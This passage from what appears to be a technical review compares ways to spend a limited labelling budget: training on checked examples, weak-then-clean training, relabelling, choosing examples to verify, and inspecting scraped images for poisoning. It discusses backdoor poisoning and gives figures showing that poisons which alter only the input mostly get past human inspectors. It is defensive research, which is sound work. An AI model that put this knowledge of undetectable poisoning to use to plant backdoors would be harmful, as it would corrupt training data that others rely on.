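r_j − r_k ≤ L(A_j − A_k) + ε₀.

A large L means workers barely distinguish between items that differ a lot in quality. The final error can then be as large as (L + 1)ε + ε₀ instead of ε.

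The inspectors' error rates from the earlier study give a rough idea of L, if r is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for a poisoned one. Inspectors accepted about 91% of the clean pictures and 11% of those in which the attacker had changed both label and input, a difference of 0.80, so L is about 1.25. When the attacker had changed only the input, they accepted over 86%, so the difference is less than 0.05 and L is more than 20. To keep the final error the same, ε would have to be almost ten times smaller. By the formulas above, each worker would then have to give over 8,000 times as many ratings, and the organiser over 90 times as many.

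If workers cannot see a change at all, they accept clean and poisoned pictures equally often. Then A_j − A_k is zero, ε₀ has to be 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many workers are honest.

The theorem defines quality by the organiser's judgement, so its guarantee can hold even when poisoned pictures enter the trusted set. If the organiser can't see the tampering, they will rate a poisoned picture as good, and so will the honest workers, so the method will accept it.

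Zeng and Shen explicitly assume that only the labels are corrupt, because whoever collects the data often controls the inputs. That is reasonable for a team that takes its own photographs, but not for one that scrapes them from the web. The semi-verified model in *Learning from Untrusted Data* allows untrusted points to be false in any way, including altered inputs. But its verified points must come from the clean distribution, so somebody has to confirm that their inputs haven't been tampered with.

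## Where should a limited labelling budget go?

A team that has paid for a few hundred checked examples can use them in a noise-correction method or a poisoning defence, or train a model directly on them. The choice affects how many examples the team should check, which ones, and how many workers should label each.

### Training on the checked examples directly

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers have overlooked the simple option. They studied weak labels, which come from cheap sources such as a keyword rule that labels every film review containing "excellent" as positive. Their eight English datasets involve classifying texts by topic, sentiment or question type, identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and marking names.

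Zhu and colleagues compared five ways to train RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, on weak labels. One was ordinary training, and two used clean examples during training, one of them the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues. In the other two, BOND and COSINE, the model learned partly from its own predictions. Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings using clean held-out examples, using weakly labelled ones, or at random, and measured how much the trained model outperformed the rules that produced the weak labels.

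All five methods beat the labelling rules when their settings were chosen using held-out examples with clean labels. They barely did so when the held-out labels were weak, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. The rules make the same mistakes on held-out texts as on training texts, so a model that copies those mistakes gets a high score. Herde and colleagues had more success with crowd labels, perhaps because workers' mistakes are less uniform.

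In most cases, the methods needed only a handful of clean examples to beat the rules, and the benefit levelled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences for marking names. But Zhu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa directly on the same clean examples, with fixed settings and no weak labels. COSINE, one of the strongest methods, did better than this direct training when there were fewer than five examples per class. With ten per class, direct training did better on three of the four text-classification datasets, and on the relation datasets it caught up at 10 to 20. For marking names, it caught up at 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, which is still only 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences that COSINE used.

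The team can also train on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. Even with five clean examples per class, this simple approach roughly matched the more elaborate methods when they received the same extra training. The reweighting method gained less from the extra training and got worse on two datasets, perhaps because it had already used the clean examples to set its weights. With 50 clean examples per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

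### Where direct training falls short

These results depend on pretraining. When Zhu and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa pretrained on far less text, the models fitted the wrong labels sooner and struggled to beat the rules. An image network trained from scratch has no knowledge from pretraining, which helps explain why a large noisy dataset beat a small clean one in Ren and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only English and mostly simple rules.

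LiLAW is a partial counterexample because it improved a pretrained image network even when most of its held-out labels were noisy. But the gain was under one percentage point, so it hardly weakens the case for comparing any new method with direct training.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested the weak-then-clean recipe on a larger language model, Llama-3 8B. A much smaller model supplied the weak labels, each costing a tenth as much as a high-quality one. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks. One unit of budget buys one high-quality label.

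| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mix splits the money roughly equally between weak and good labels. At 1,025, it spends only about 4% on weak labels, because they are so cheap. Weak labels are therefore most useful to a team that can't afford enough good ones. Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service would accept.

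Neither study tested backdoors. A team that trains a trustworthy pretrained model only on untampered examples avoids any backdoor from the poisoned data. The weak-then-clean recipe doesn't give this protection, because its first stage may introduce a backdoor and its second stage is ordinary fine-tuning, which did little against the universal backdoor on ImageNet. A team that suspects poisoning and has enough clean examples to train on those alone should probably give up the small gain in accuracy from the untrusted data.

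### One label per example or several?

Relabelling examples makes their labels more reliable, but the same money could buy labels for new examples. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared the two options on 12 two-class datasets, using decision trees and simulated workers. When unlabelled examples were free, the better choice depended on the workers' accuracy and on how much the model could still learn from new examples. On a mushroom dataset, labelling new examples worked better with 50 initial examples and workers who were right 80% of the time, while relabelling worked better with 100 initial examples and workers who were right only 60% of the time.

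The case for relabelling is stronger when examples are expensive to obtain, as medical scans are. Sheng and colleagues tested this with examples that cost three times as much as a label and workers who were 60% accurate. Five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. At that accuracy, training on every label an example received, weighted by its share of the votes, often worked better than training on the majority label. When workers were 80% accurate, the choice between them made no difference.

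Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make a better case for single labels. With one label per example, the Dawid–Skene model has no disagreements to learn from and rates every worker as perfect. Their method compares workers with a classifier instead:

1. Train a classifier on the workers' labels.
2. Treat its predictions as the true classes, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix from them.
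3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true class, given the workers' labels and matrices.
4. Retrain the classifier with these probabilities as weights.

For two classes and a fixed total number of labels, they prove a limit on the classifier's extra error that is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of labels per example and β is the average probability that Bayes' rule still gives to the wrong class. More labels per example lower β but leave fewer examples, which is why √r is in the numerator. The table gives this factor for equally accurate workers, calculated from the paper's formula for β. Lower is better.

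| Worker accuracy | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.0 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Collecting one label per example is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. A worker with 80% accuracy falls just short of this threshold, but the difference between one label and three is only 6%. The proof also requires a very large dataset, about 600,000 labels for 15 workers and 95% confidence.

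In experiments, single labels worked best even when workers were much less accurate. Khetan and colleagues simulated CIFAR-10 labelling in which about 20% of workers were always right and the rest guessed among the ten classes. Their method did best with one label per picture, whereas a classifier trained on Dawid–Skene probabilities improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. Single labels also worked best on MS-COCO, a set of photographs with real crowd labels, when the total number of labels was fixed at 35,000. The method needs many labels from each worker, because it can't estimate a worker's accuracy from only a few pictures.

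Later work doesn't support a general rule either way. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled noise to handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important as the noise increased. Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, found that text models trained on many labels per example did not always beat those trained on one or a few. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found similarly mixed results for marking objects in images. In a related comparison for search engines, *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for each of many queries produced better rankings than marking several for fewer queries.

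The team can buy two labels per picture and a third only if the first two disagree, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If there are two classes and workers are right 80% of the time, the first two labels agree on 68% of pictures, so the average is 2.32 labels per picture and 1,500 labels cover 647 pictures instead of 500. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses a similar idea and stops buying labels for a picture once confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, this method labelled about 23% to 50% more pictures, depending on the labellers' reliability.

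### Which examples to check

A random sample is the safest way to measure how often labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of the scraped labels are wrong, and the team checks only the labels that differ from a classifier's predictions. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, about half of such labels were wrong, so a simple count would put the error rate near 50%. Gold Loss Correction (GLC) would also estimate misleading error rates from such a set. Drawing equal numbers from each class, which worked well for SAGE, does less harm because the team can correct for it.

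For training, disputed examples may be more useful than random ones. Zhu and colleagues varied the proportion of clean examples whose weak labels were already right. Training on weak labels and then on clean ones worked best when this proportion was about 50%, and much less well when it was above 70%, because an example that confirms a weak label does little to correct the model. With 10% noise, a team would have to check about 500 random examples to find 50 wrong labels, but only about 100 disputed ones if half of those are wrong.

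Choosing examples that the model is unsure about gives less consistent results. Mallen and Belrose trained their model on weak labels, then bought high-quality labels for the examples whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 and did not improve at larger budgets. This gain is weak evidence, since results varied by one to two points between runs. The team also has to finish the first stage of training before it can order the labels.

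To choose which examples to relabel, Sheng and colleagues recommend combining the model's uncertainty with the uncertainty of the votes. They measure vote uncertainty as the probability that the majority is wrong, assuming at the start that every level of agreement is equally likely. This probability is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after a 3–0 vote and practically zero after a 600–400 vote. A simpler rule based only on how mixed the votes are would keep relabelling the 600–400 example and never return to a 3–0 vote that was wrong. With workers who were right 60% of the time, the combined measure gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every example received the same number of extra labels.

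TARS, a method by Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, in *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, advises a team on which labels an expert should correct. It scores each one by

P(label is wrong) × (accuracy after correcting it − current accuracy).

Suppose one label has a 40% chance of being wrong, but correcting it would not change the model, so its score is zero. Another has a 10% chance of being wrong, but correcting it would raise accuracy by two points. Its score is 0.2 points, so the expert should check it first. TARS estimates the model's accuracy before and after each correction from held-out noisy labels and the workers' known error rates. It then adjusts the ranking to favour examples on which the model is unsure.

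In tests where 40% of one class carried the other's label, TARS beat two simpler strategies on all four datasets. The first corrected the labels most likely to be wrong, and the second tried to reduce the model's error as measured on the noisy labels. When 20% of the labels in each class were wrong, the model was already about as good as one trained on true labels, so checking labels had little benefit. The team can find this out before the expert starts by using TARS to estimate the model's true accuracy.

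The paper reports that correcting 100 labels in an artificial dataset raised accuracy from 77% to 94%. Either this result or the description of the dataset must be wrong, because the dataset as described consists of two overlapping clouds of points that no classifier could separate with more than about 69% accuracy. The tests also used small datasets, a simple model and an expert who never makes mistakes. TARS retrains the model for every candidate label, which is impractical for a large neural network. *Label Alchemy* (Ghiassi, 2024) describes QActor, a method for neural networks that separates probably clean labels from probably wrong ones and then selects informative examples for an expert.

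None of these experiments involves choosing trusted examples for the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues, but the method relies on the average gradient over the trusted examples, which offers some guidance. With two classes, the gradient at the network's output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A correctly labelled husky contributes 0.01 if the network gives that label 99% probability and 0.8 if it gives it only 20%, so checking many easy pictures adds little. But a mislabelled easy picture contributes 0.99 in the wrong direction, as much as 99 correctly labelled ones, so trusted examples need to be accurately labelled as well as informative.

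Uncertainty is a poor guide for finding backdoor poisons. A model that has learned the trigger is usually confident about the poisoned examples, so a search for uncertain ones tends to miss them. Images the model is uncertain about are also unsuitable for a detector that needs to learn what normal inputs look like.

### Three ways to spend 1,500 labels

Suppose the team can buy 1,500 labels from workers who are right 80% of the time, for pictures split evenly between huskies and wolves. It can label 1,500 pictures once, 500 three times or 300 five times. If the workers make mistakes independently, the majority label is right 80%, 89.6% or 94.2% of the time, respectively.

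With GLC, the choice can depend on whether the team corrects for workers' errors. Suppose 70% of huskies and 10% of wolves in the scrape are labelled "husky", and GLC has to estimate the first rate. With single labels, a fifth of the supposed huskies in the trusted set are wolves, so GLC's estimate centres on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. The team can correct for this if it knows how accurate the workers are. The table shows the typical error in the estimate, including sampling error, without and with the correction. The last column assumes that the team estimates the workers' accuracy from 300 extra answers to gold questions.

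| Plan | Wrong labels | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 pictures, one label each | 300 | 12 points | 3.4 points |
| 500 pictures, three labels each | 52 | 7 points | 3.8 points |
| 300 pictures, five labels each | 17 | 5 points | 4.3 points |

Five labels per picture are clearly best without the correction, but single labels are slightly better with it, for much the same reason as in the experiments by Khetan and colleagues. Standard GLC doesn't include this correction and also trains directly on the trusted labels, so the team should normally choose five labels per picture.

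The same plan suits reweighting, which needs few trusted pictures, and direct training of a pretrained model. Even if the 300 pictures covered ten classes instead of two, there would be 30 per class, well above the point at which direct training usually performed better on text. If an expert reviews the 77 or so pictures with a 3–2 vote, only about two wrong labels remain. Three labels per picture make more sense when a team needs 500 examples or has many rare classes, and can pay for an expert to review about three times as many disputed pictures. Single labels are best for training a classifier with a method that estimates each worker's errors, if each worker labels enough pictures.

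FLTrust needs about 100 root examples, so the plan with five labels per picture is more than enough if the inputs come from a source the team controls. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU usually assume 1,000 examples. Only the single-label plan supplies that many, and it leaves a fifth of them mislabelled. If the team instead photographs 1,000 animals of known breed, it needs few crowd labels and knows that nobody has altered the pictures.

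If the pictures come from the web, the team might use the 1,500 answers to check whether each picture has been tampered with or mislabelled. The table applies the inspectors' error rates from the study by Zeng and colleagues to a scrape in which 1% of the pictures are poisoned, assuming that the team discards a picture if anyone rejects it and that the inspectors make mistakes independently.

| Inspectors per picture | Pictures accepted | Contamination: label and input changed | Contamination: input only changed |
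|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 1,350 | 0.12% | 0.95% |
| Three | about 370 | 0.002% | 0.85% |
| Five | about 185 | under 0.001% | 0.76% |

Three inspectors per picture are a reasonable choice against attacks that also change the label, although more poisons would remain than the table shows if the inspectors miss the same ones. Adding a fourth and fifth inspector mainly shrinks the set. When the attacker changes only the input, even five inspectors barely reduce the contamination, so the money would be better spent on pictures from a controlled source or on a forensic examiner.
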